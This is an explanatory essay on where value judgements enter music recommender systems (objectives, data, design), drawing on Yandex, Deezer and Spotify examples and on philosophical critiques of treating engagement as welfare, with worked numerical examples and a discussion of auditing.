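# Value judgements in recommender systems and how they are audited

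## How a recommender works and where value judgements enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a catalogue for a particular person. Streaming services use recommenders to choose songs and films, online shops to suggest books, and social media companies to fill feeds. Recommenders developed from the filtering systems of the 1990s and now influence much of what people hear, watch and read.

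Recommending anything requires some view of what a good recommendation is. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi observe in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that the usual description of the task, finding good items, is too broad to act on. Someone has to specify which options are available, what counts as a good recommendation and how to evaluate the results. Designers still have to make these choices after ruling out bad items. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give the example of news, where banning false stories does not determine which true ones to show. A value judgement, or normative assumption, is a view of what is good, fair or worth having that a design choice presupposes, even if nobody stated it.

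Value judgements enter a recommender through its objective, its data and its design. The objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to maximise, such as expected plays. The data are the records the system learns from, along with the rules that turn behaviour into records. Design covers the remaining choices, such as which songs are eligible and how the screen looks. All three affect how a streaming service handles a new song.

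### From upload to shortlist

The song has to enter the catalogue, and then the part of the catalogue that the recommender may draw on. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, decides these separately. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, as Wendel reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Listeners can still search for these tracks, but Deezer keeps them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and it excluded over 42 million in this way between January 2025 and August 2026. The company gives transparency and fraud as its reasons. Up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, but the rule covers honest uploads too. In a blind test for a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one, so the rule excludes tracks for their origin rather than their sound.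 Deezer has also announced that it will delete tracks that are linked to fraud or have had no plays for several months, as Belfiore reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026), so a track must keep being played to stay available.

Next the service needs a description of the song. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by engineers at the Russian service Yandex Music, gives an unusually full account of how a live system produces one. The engineers feed the first 90 seconds of audio, together with the title, artists and tags, into a pretrained model, which turns them into a list of numbers. They then adjust the numbers so that tracks with similar listening patterns end up close together. To learn which tracks belong together, they collected 20 million pairs of tracks by the same artist that people listened to in common, and 220 to 240 million pairs by different artists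 that the existing recommender had served together in one response. Similarity between songs by different artists therefore partly reflects which songs an earlier recommender served together.

No service can examine tens of millions of songs closely for every request, so a first stage that takes little computation, called candidate generation, draws up a shortlist. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes its job as catching the relevant items even if it also lets in some irrelevant ones. Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) report in *Gryphon* that Yandex's established pipeline used more than 15 candidate generators to propose 10,000 songs per request, and a second filter passed 3,000 of them to the final ranker. Later stages cannot bring back a song that has been left out. When the team replaced this whole arrangement with a single generator that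 supplied 1,000 candidates, total listening time did not change significantly, which they counted as a success. They reported on listening time, active users and unfinished tracks, but not on which artists had dropped out of the pool.

### Four listeners and four songs

The most common way to guess whether someone will like a song is collaborative filtering, which recommends items liked by people whose past behaviour resembles the user's. Most of Deezer's personalised recommenders rely on it, according to *Text2Playlist* (2025). Since few listeners rate songs, the method usually uses implicit feedback, which is behaviour treated as a sign of liking. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (2013), the online reissue of a 1998 paper, already distinguished explicit votes from votes inferred from behaviour.

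An invented example shows how a recommender works. The table gives each listener's longest play of each song in seconds, with a dash for no play. Song D is the new release.

| Listener | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 210 | 195 | – | – |
| Yusuf | 180 | 200 | 240 | – |
| Ines | – | 190 | 35 | – |
| Tom | 205 | 12 | – | – |

Suppose that a play of at least 30 seconds counts as liking and everything else counts as zero. Let the similarity of two listeners be the number of songs they both like. The score of a song for a listener is then the sum of the similarities of all the other listeners who like it:

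score(*u*, *i*) = Σ sim(*u*, *v*) × like(*v*, *i*), summed over the other listeners *v*.

Marta shares two songs with Yusuf, one with Ines and one with Tom. Yusuf and Ines like song C, so its score for Marta is 2 + 1 = 3, and the system recommends it.

The result depends on the 30-second rule. Ines gave up on song C after 35 seconds, but her play counts as much as Yusuf's full one. If the threshold were 60 seconds, song C's score for Marta would drop to 2. Tom skipped song B after 12 seconds, which this scheme records as a zero, as if he had never heard it. Song B therefore scores 2 for Tom and song C scores 1, so the system offers him the song he has just rejected. To prevent this, someone has to decide that a skip counts against a song, and by how much.

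Song D scores zero for everyone because its column is empty, so its score is a sum of zeros whatever similarities are used. More elaborate systems replace the counting with learned lists of numbers for each listener and each song, but they can't learn useful numbers for a song without plays either. This is the new-item, or "cold start", problem, and the remedy is to use something else in place of behaviour.

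When a song is too new to have a listening history, recommenders usually rely on its audio and metadata. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan and colleagues, 2026) adds the artist's earlier songs, on the assumption that people who played those are a good guide to who will want the new one. In the paper's tests, methods that drew on the artist scored more than twice as high on standard accuracy measures as methods that used only content. However, the tests included only artists who already appeared in the training data. Debut artists have no earlier listeners, so an approach that works well for most new songs helps them least, even though they have the least exposure.

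### From behaviour to a score

Once song D has some plays, the recommender can predict how a given listener will respond to it. The prediction depends on how the service interprets its logs. Spotify counts a stream when someone plays a song for at least 30 seconds, according to *How your streams are counted*. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) use the same threshold to separate listens from skips on Deezer. A threshold that, as they note, the industry largely uses to decide payment is therefore also used to measure taste.

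Skips are harder to interpret. *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems* (2017) rests on the intuition that people cut short tracks they don't like. Most skips happen in the first few seconds, which *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) takes as a sign of quick negative aesthetic judgement. But *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) points out that people also skip songs they like because they heard them recently. Skips can be compared with explicit ratings on Pandora, an American internet radio service where users can also press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024), a model trained on Pandora data learned a representation of skips with a similarity of 0.82 to thumbs-down and 0.16 to thumbs-up (1 would mean identical direction), so on average a skip leans strongly negative.

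When a listener skips a new song early, it may only mean that they do not know the song yet. Sguerra and colleagues found that the chance of a listener staying with a song for at least 30 seconds rises until around the tenth play and then declines. When they weighted plays by reliability, the share of held-out songs that their system placed in its top ten rose from 2.39% to 2.47% on Deezer data, a small but real gain. Logs can support finer distinctions than most systems make. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019) shows that Spotify's logs distinguish several degrees of skip and record why each track started and ended.

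Yandex's engineers settled the matter with a ranking of responses: like above play, play above skip, skip above dislike. For two neighbouring recommendations *i* and *j*, where *i* got the better response, they train one part of the model to reduce the penalty

−log σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ),

in which *s* is a song's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as the better-received song pulls ahead. Other parts of the model predict single responses separately, and a formula with fixed weights merges the predictions into one score.

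Those weights are a clear example of a value judgement in the objective, and the team tested three settings of one of them on live users. With no extra weight on predicted likes, listening time rose 2.05% over the existing system and likes did not change significantly. With a moderate weight, listening time rose 2.45% and likes rose 6.56%. With twice that weight, likes rose 11.93%, but the gain in listening time was only 2.28%, and the gain in active users was 1.53%, down from 1.83%. These declines may be noise. If they are real, choosing between the last two settings means deciding how many extra likes justify smaller gains in listening time and active users, which the results cannot settle. The choice of main metric also varied within one company. Tikhonovich and colleagues call total listening time the service's primary engagement metric, but two months later the Sona engineers put active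 users first. Whether any of these figures reflects what is good for the listener is also disputed.

Familiar music has an advantage under most of these measures. The Sona engineers write that familiar tracks "reliably sustain time spent", while the benefits of discovery appear only over a longer horizon. Some designers put the preference directly into the score. *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation* (2026), an entry in a research competition, adds 0.05 × popularity/100 to each song's score so that "cold items" do not dominate when scores are nearly equal. But to reach a target for catalogue diversity, the same system also cuts a track's score by a quarter for each earlier session in which it recommended that track, down to a floor of 25%.

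Commercial considerations can also affect a recommender's scores, and Spotify acknowledges that they may influence its recommendations. In its Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, which makes the song more likely to appear in personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. Spotify says it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy.

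### The list, the log and the next model

A recommender may pass over the highest-scoring item. Yandex's established recommender never puts two tracks by the same artist in one response, which spreads exposure across artists but frustrates anyone who wants to hear an album. Exposure means how often and how prominently an item or artist appears, and prominence depends on placement. A listener on a phone can scroll past the first suggestion, but on a smart speaker, where Yandex tested Sona, playback starts without the user naming an artist, genre or mood, so the listener hears whatever the system chose first.

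Then the service logs the listener's response. It can do this only for songs that somebody played, so the log holds no evidence in favour of a song that never made the list. Before training on the log, Yandex also removes fraud, bots and users with very short histories, whose data would otherwise dominate the training. This is a sensible engineering precaution, but it also makes newcomers' tastes count for less in what everyone hears. Some services now collect more than behaviour. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) covers Taste Profile, a feature that lets eligible paying subscribers describe in words what they want to hear next.

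Recommendations shape users' behaviour, and retraining the model on that behaviour shapes the next recommendations, creating a feedback loop. Yandex delivers an updated Sona model every 10 minutes, and half of all listening events reach the serving model within 45 minutes. In a seven-day test, Sona raised active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. It also covered less of the catalogue than the system it replaced, which the team wants to investigate before full deployment.

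It matters whether a value judgement sits in the objective, the data or the design, because fixing one does not fix the others. The grading of responses, the weight on likes and the choice of measure belong to the objective. The 30-second threshold, the interpretation of skips, the missing newcomers and the second-hand notion of similarity belong to the data. Deezer's exclusions, the shortlist, the one-track-per-artist rule and Discovery Mode belong to the design. If Yandex replaced listening time with a measure of how much people valued their music, its recommender would still learn from the old log and choose from the same shortlist.

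### Embodying a value, uneven outcomes and unfair outcomes

One could claim from Sona's narrower coverage that the system embodies a value, that its outcomes are uneven, or that its outcomes are unfair. Critics of recommenders often conflate these three claims.

Reading a recommender's objective, data rules and design can establish that it embodies a value judgement, because this is a claim about the choices made in building it. The popularity bonus of 0.05 points, for example, embodies a preference for the familiar even if it never changes a list of recommendations.

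Whether a recommender's results count as uneven depends on the standard they are compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 80% of a playlist recommender's suggestions went to 10% of artists, which is very uneven if the standard is equal shares. But close to half of the tracks in users' own playlists occurred only once, so people's own choices also left many songs with almost no audience. The 80% figure alone doesn't measure how much of the concentration the recommender added. A recommender can also produce uneven results without a biased design, since a system with no popularity term will still favour whatever most people play.

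Calling a recommender unfair requires a moral premise as well as measurements. Milano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ethical harm, a loss of utility and a violation of rights, and give unfair treatment as an example of the second. An artist who gets fewer plays loses something, but so does every artist whom listeners dislike. To call the loss unfair, one has to say what the artist was owed, perhaps the same chance of being recommended as an equally well-liked artist, and show that the system did not provide it. Perfectly equal exposure might also be unfair to artists whose work people want far more.

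An audit, meaning a systematic test of a recommender's behaviour against a stated standard, therefore requires three decisions before anyone looks at the results. The first is whose interests to consider. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) lists artists, labels, the streaming service, listeners and even concert venues as parties to music recommendation, with goals that can conflict. The second is which outcome to measure, because exposure, income and enjoyment can change in different directions. The third is the baseline, the distribution to compare the recommendations with. Suppose folk music makes up 20% of a catalogue, 5% of what people play and 8% of what they get recommended. Folk is badly underexposed relative to the catalogue but overexposed relative to listening, so an auditor who chose the baseline after seeing those figures could reach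 either verdict.

Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about these claims. Researchers can use philosophical argument to test whether giving people what they click on amounts to giving them what they want. They can use documents, code and staff accounts to find out which judgements people wrote into a system. With recorded listening data, they can work out how an algorithm would distribute its recommendations among known listeners, and with simulations they can study how small differences might grow over many rounds under certain assumptions. Outside auditors record what a live platform recommends, in some cases by using sock-puppet accounts that imitate users. Experiments on working platforms can isolate the effects of a change in the recommender. Only interviews with artists and listeners can establish what they consider unfair, and why.

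## The claim that recommenders give people what they want

The usual justification for a recommender is that it gives people what they want, and even the name suggests this. Paul Resnick and Hal Varian introduced the term "recommender systems" in 1997, in a special section of *Communications of the ACM*. A blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that the name presented these systems as sources of recommendations, though they could also have been called mechanisms of influence.

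The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, classify the usual justification as welfare consequentialist. It judges a recommender by its effects on people's welfare, and it takes people to be better off the more they get what they prefer. Written out, the argument runs:

1. What people do reveals what they prefer.
2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. So a recommender that predicts what people will do, and offers them items accordingly, makes them better off.

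The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people already have these preferences and the recommender only has to discover them.

Khosrowi and Beck think this justification is defective. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. They do not ask designers to give up on welfare, and in a talk on the same argument in the seminar series *Philosophy of science of decision making*, Beck (2026) called for "behaviorally informed" recommenders that rest on an explicit theory of welfare. Their criticism applies separately to the step from choice to preference, the step from preference to welfare, and the assumption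 that preferences come first.

### What a choice reveals

Economists call the first premise revealed preference. When someone picks one thing over an available alternative, the choice is supposed to show that they prefer it. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that observers cannot infer preferences from actions alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) illustrates the objection with a smoker lighting a cigarette. The smoker may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack, and an onlooker can't tell which.

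Brown then imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The person may like such videos and want more of them. The video may also have just caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, prefer more like the one they skipped, or consider both a waste of time. They may have stopped watching because their spouse started talking, or watched because they hated the video. The log contains the same twelve seconds in all six cases, but only the first is a good reason to recommend more such videos. Music logs are at least as ambiguous, since a complete play may mean that a listener loved the song or found it too inoffensive to switch off.

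Such mistakes cancel out over millions of plays if they are random, but *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they lean in one direction, because clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

Random errors in measuring taste can also harm some people more than others. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, analyses a market with a majority and a minority taste. When measurement is equally noisy for both groups, recommendations are more concentrated and welfare is more unequal than if the recommender knew everyone's taste. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 listeners prefer pop and 20 prefer folk, and the logs are right about three in four listeners in each group. Then 35 people are logged as folk fans, of whom 15 prefer folk and 20 prefer pop. A recommender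 that picks each person's more likely taste will play pop even to those 35, so all 100 listeners get pop, including the 20 who prefer folk. Haupt also finds that other patterns of noise can make recommendations either more or less concentrated.

### When more listening means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the best-developed account of systematic mistakes about what users want. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well, and the paper likewise assumes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so whatever goes wrong in its model comes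 from misreading users.

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2", and treat the preferences of system 2 as what the person really wants. In their model, applied to songs, each song is worth *v* on average to the listener while her considered interest lasts. By listening to each song, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each song, her interest continues with probability *q*. Separately, each song has a probability *p* of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes straight on to the next song without deciding whether to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

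A session therefore has two phases. Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) songs on average, and each of them gives her a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) songs on average, and each of those costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If her expected welfare would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app.

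Suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1. The table shows what happens as the music changes.

| The music | Songs she wants | Extra songs | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Some pull (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 1/2) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Strong pull (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Very strong pull (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 9/10) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
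| More lasting interest (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

As the pull increases from nothing to very strong, her sessions nearly triple in length and her welfare falls by 90%. Once *p* passes 10/11, her expected welfare is negative and she quits. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. It also couldn't tell strong pull from more lasting interest from her sessions, because both produce sessions of ten songs, even though her welfare is 5 with strong pull and 20 with more lasting interest.

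Impulsive appeal isn't always bad in this model, since catchy songs may also be better. If each song's value rises with its pull, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, her welfare rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement can be a misleading measure even without impulse, if people need more time to get what they came for, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

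The model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge, but someone has to measure how moreish a real service's content is. Brown describes a relevant experiment on phone use by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which participants could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who restrict themselves in this way evidently don't regard all their past use as what they wanted.

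Music may be less prone to the problem. The loss in the second phase is proportional to *W*, and someone who plays music while cooking gives up almost nothing by hearing one more song. The more likely harm is that the wrong music plays. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants calm music while working and lets autoplay choose the songs, on a platform that profits from long sessions. Suppose she listens for ten songs when the music is lively and five when it is calm. To make calm music the more profitable choice for the platform, she has to act against her own impulses and reject lively music more than half the times it comes up.

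### Whether people benefit from getting what they prefer

Even if a recommender could read preferences perfectly, the second premise would still need a defence, because people prefer things out of habit or in ignorance of the alternatives. Philosophers who want to keep the link between preference and welfare often restrict it to informed preferences, roughly those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli answers several objections to this approach, including the objection that nobody could feasibly work out what these preferences are.

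Even if that defence succeeds, it is little help to recommenders. People use a recommender because they don't know most of the catalogue, so their choices are uninformed almost by definition. A log can show that someone played the first of ten suggested songs, but not which song they would have picked after hearing all ten.

Brown instead draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something, such as hearing the same comforting album again, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing to be more curious about music. For Frankfurt, people act authentically when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown argues that recommenders work against this by design, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people endorse.

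Brown, like Kleinberg and colleagues, treats what people want on reflection as the better guide to their welfare. For Kleinberg and colleagues this is a modelling assumption, and it isn't always right. Someone may wish they enjoyed opera mainly because it is respectable, and feel guilty about loving a silly pop song that makes them happy every morning. The guilt is the more reflective attitude, but it is hard to see why it should be the better guide to their welfare.

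### Preferences that the recommender shapes

The justification also assumes that preferences exist before the recommender does anything. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) address this problem in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, where they call predictions performative when they steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Suppose a smart speaker starts playing song C because a model predicts that Marta will listen to it. She is busy and lets it run, so the log records a correct prediction. She might have let song D run as well. The model's accuracy is then partly due to the speaker's control over what she hears, and nobody can tell from the accuracy figure how much.

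In this example Marta's taste stays the same and only her behaviour changes, but a recommender might also change the taste itself. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received "like" and "dislike" cues about songs from systems that were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Participants could tell the systems apart within the first ten trials. The cues affected their preferences among the songs, especially when they trusted the system. With the system that was usually wrong, they tended to expect more from songs with a "dislike" cue and less from songs with a "like" cue. This reversal suggests that people used the cues to judge what to expect, and is weaker evidence that the cues changed what they enjoy.

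Recommenders may change users' preferences more deeply over time. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), training a recommender for long-run results creates an incentive to manipulate users' preferences through its recommendations. A user with predictable tastes is easier to keep. Systems that optimise only for the next response avoid this incentive, but they can still shift preferences in undesirable ways.

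If preferences change in this way, so does the standard of success. Imagine that Marta loved jazz in January but, after a year of recommendations, prefers ambient music and gets plenty of it. The service has done well by her current preferences but badly by the ones she had in January, and preference satisfaction offers no neutral way to choose between the two. Economists call preferences that depend on the policy under assessment endogenous, and *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) addresses the same problem for large-scale interventions.

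Friends, radio presenters and record shops also shape people's taste, and many people are grateful to them, so shaping taste is not necessarily wrong. A complaint about recommenders therefore has to be about how they do it. One plausible test is whether listeners would still endorse the change in their taste once they understood how it happened.

Researchers' usual tests are circular in a related way. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) write in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that recommender research treats behaviour "as truth". A typical test hides part of a person's history and checks whether the algorithm can recover it. This rewards an algorithm for finding what the person found anyway and gives it no credit for finding something better. Statistical corrections can adjust for what an earlier recommender showed, but they cannot properly evaluate relevant items the person never saw.

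### Acquired tastes and popular songs

People often come to love music that they disliked at first. Deezer's listeners became less likely to skip a song over its first ten or so plays, which may be because it grew familiar, although the less keen listeners may have stopped playing it. Someone who finds free jazz unpleasant but wants to learn to enjoy it will skip most of it, so a recommender that learns from skips will stop recommending the music she is trying to get used to. But a recommender that kept playing what people skip would irritate the many listeners who don't like free jazz and don't want to learn to. Both groups' skips look the same, so the system needs other information, and the easiest way to get it is to ask listeners what they want.

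One might judge by what the listener later prefers. If she loves free jazz after ten plays, the perseverance was worth it. But people also come to accept whatever is on offer. Philosophers call a preference fitted to limited options an adaptive preference, and the stock example is the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A listener who hears nothing but chart pop may be content because she has stopped imagining anything else, and her contentment is then poor evidence that the service is good for her. An adaptive preference is less likely than an acquired taste to survive a return to wider options. A service could test for this by offering the missing music again, as prominently as the rest, and seeing whether she still passes it over.

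Recommenders sometimes help people change in ways they had not planned. Brown tells the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She could not have asked for these recommendations in advance. But people also misread their recommendations. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. In fact, the recommender showed her the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on.

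The data behind collaborative filtering could help people who want to acquire a taste. Brown draws on decision theorists who argue that it is rational to consult the experience of similar people before a major choice, such as whether to have a child. A streaming service could tell a listener how many people with a similar listening history came to enjoy free jazz after persisting with it, and leave the decision to her.

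Popularity is good evidence of which songs are better only if people encountered the songs on similar terms and judged them independently. A recommender that promotes popular songs undermines both conditions. Suppose a service shows one song to 10,000 people, 400 of whom play it again, and another to 500 people, 50 of whom play it again. Eight times as many people replayed the first song, but they were only 4% of those who were shown it, compared with 10% for the second. The higher rate doesn't prove that the second song is better, because the 500 may already have been fans of the artist. Even if both conditions were met, a count of listeners would favour a song that everyone mildly likes over one that a few people love. For a new user, though, popularity may be the best available guide to what they will like.

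### In defence of behaviour

The objections so far show that behaviour is an imperfect guide to welfare. Defenders of using behaviour can answer that the alternatives are worse. An expert who picks songs for a million strangers knows nothing about most of them and has personal tastes. Behavioural data comes from the person concerned, covers everyone, costs little to collect and includes pleasures that people would be embarrassed to admit to.

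Asking people what they want has problems too. Someone who gives one song five stars and another four has ranked them, but has not said how much more they like the first. Said and colleagues complain that researchers routinely treat the steps between stars as equal. Surveys produce far less data than logs do, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. People can also describe the listener they would like to be. And Brown mentions psychological research in which people form some preferences only when asked about them, so a survey, like a recommender, can shape the preferences it is supposed to measure.

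Both kinds of evidence can mislead, but in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to find out when engagement can be trusted. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A service could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. The gap between intended and actual use would show how strongly the service draws people in, as with the listener in the example above who wanted five songs and played ten. Eliminating regretted listening would be a poor objective, however, because a service would meet it if nobody opened the app. Using behaviour alone, a service can also check whether longer sessions go along with fewer people coming back. Yandex's two main metrics, total listening time and active users, both reflect the loss of people who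 leave, which average session length would miss.

The objection from paternalism is more fundamental. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good, and critics of engagement can sound as if they want to do that. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) illustrates the worry. It envisages recommenders evolving into "eudaemonic systems", which would orient people towards the best lives for them and perhaps meet their needs before they felt them. A streaming company has no authority to decide how its customers should live, and a record of their clicks does not qualify it to make that decision.

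Much of what critics of optimising for engagement propose would not override users' choices. A music service is paternalistic if, for a listener's own good, it withholds a song she requests. With autoplay, she has not requested a particular song, so the service has to choose one. Choosing the song she would be happier to have heard imposes on her no more than choosing the one that would keep her listening longest. Limits and reminders that she sets for herself do not override her choices either, because they enforce her own decision.

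People who keep subscribing to a service can be said to accept its objective only if they know what it is. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Dokoupil and Peska found that users' beliefs about recommenders' objectives differ substantially from what the systems optimise.

Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder, the person wants to see dieting videos, and research indicates that such videos harm people with the condition. Refusing to show the videos would be paternalistic but might still be right. Little in a music catalogue is as risky, so the case for overriding a listener's explicit request is weak.

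These arguments show that plays are evidence of benefit only if further assumptions hold. Researchers can test those assumptions on a particular service, for example by comparing what its ranking promotes with what users say they want, as they have done on Twitter. A service with mild content and stable tastes might serve its listeners well by maximising plays.

### Other things to aim for

Stray and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, listed the values that recommenders could serve. They combined four earlier lists and discussed the result with about 40 people at a workshop. Of the 29 participants who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Because nearly all the participants were in the United States, the team added ideas from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophies that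 emphasise bonds between people. The final list has about thirty values in six groups: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety and societal values. The values include entertainment, personal growth, fairness and tradition.

The team does not present the list as universal or rank the values on it. They stress that the values conflict, for instance when entertaining content satisfies people now but informative content would benefit them later. An engineer therefore can't derive an objective from the list alone and has to decide which value comes first. The main alternatives to engagement lead to quite different objectives.

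The smallest departure is to aim for considered preference. The system would maximise the predicted chance that a listener, asked the next day, would say the session had been worthwhile. Designers who choose this still accept that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and change only the evidence they use to determine what people prefer. They would have to extrapolate from the minority of listeners who answer surveys, which has the problems described above.

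Autonomy is harder to quantify. A recommender that maximised how often people adjusted their settings would pester them. Autonomy makes more sense as a constraint that the service must follow a listener's explicit instructions, even when it predicts fewer plays as a result. Brown discusses several ways to obtain these instructions, including surveys, a choice of ranking services from outside companies, and recommenders that people can talk to. Many users ignore the controls they already have, and Stray and colleagues point out that fake controls can make people more satisfied without improving anything. Listeners who specify everything they hear may also miss discoveries like House's. To address this, Brown suggests telling people which groups they resemble and asking whether they want more of what those groups enjoy.

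Public broadcasters have traditionally had aims that concern the audience as a whole. *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* points out that many studies show recommenders amplifying some genres and creators while overlooking others, but that these studies don't define good curation. It contrasts personalisation with public-service norms for curating culture. Under such norms, a recommender might maximise the share of the population that encounters a chosen range of works, such as music from the country's minority languages. A measure called commonality attempts to quantify this. A service could please every listener and still fail by this standard if no two groups ever heard the same things. Somebody also has to choose the range of works, and private streaming companies have nothing comparable to the mandate that a public broadcaster can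 cite to justify its choice.

The usual justification for recommenders refers only to what users prefer, so it ignores fairness to creators. A music recommender could include creators by adding artists' benefits to listeners' benefits and maximising the total. Milano, in *Evaluating recommender systems*, sees two problems with this kind of consequentialist evaluation. First, the people a recommendation affects may not match the categories in the system, as when a database has one entry for a band and none for the session musicians who played on its album. Second, the interests of different groups may be hard to compare from a neutral standpoint. It is unclear how many listeners would have to be slightly disappointed to outweigh one musician losing their living. A designer could avoid this sum by maximising listeners' benefit while guaranteeing some minimum exposure for artists whom people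 like equally well when they hear them. The size of that minimum would still determine how much enjoyment listeners give up for artists.

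## What platforms' documents, code and staff reveal

A platform's research papers, help pages and code can show which value judgements went into its recommender. The easiest to find are the weights in a ranking formula. Suppose a music service predicts how likely a listener is to play a song to the end and how likely she is to save it to her library, then adds the two probabilities. This formula gives finishing a song and saving it equal weight.

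| Song | Chance of a full play | Chance of a save | Score with equal weights | Score if a save counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The service recommends song A when the weights are equal and song B when saves get the heavier weight, although its predictions about the listener are the same in both cases. The songs tie when a save counts for 3⅓ full plays, so anyone who picks a weight of five has decided that a save is worth more than that. Data can inform the decision, for instance by showing that people who save songs keep their subscriptions longer, but only once someone has decided that the goal is to keep subscribers.

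Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction for X, formerly Twitter. They describe estimating how people will react to a post as forecasting, and setting the value of each reaction as the platform's judgement. They also treat adding the weighted reactions together as a choice. In a sum, a high chance of one reaction makes up for a low chance of another at a fixed rate, so a post can rank highly on likes alone even if nobody is likely to reply. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and propose a threshold that a post must reach before its other reactions count in full. If the music service halved the score of any song with less than a 5% chance of a save, song A's score with equal weights would drop to 0.31 and song B would rank above it, even with the weights unchanged.

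The threshold also involves a judgement. Li and Gao class replies and quotes as thoughtful, and likes and reposts as instant, because replies and quotes take more effort. This classes an insult typed in three seconds as thoughtful and a like from someone who read a long article to the end as instant.

### Objectives in research papers

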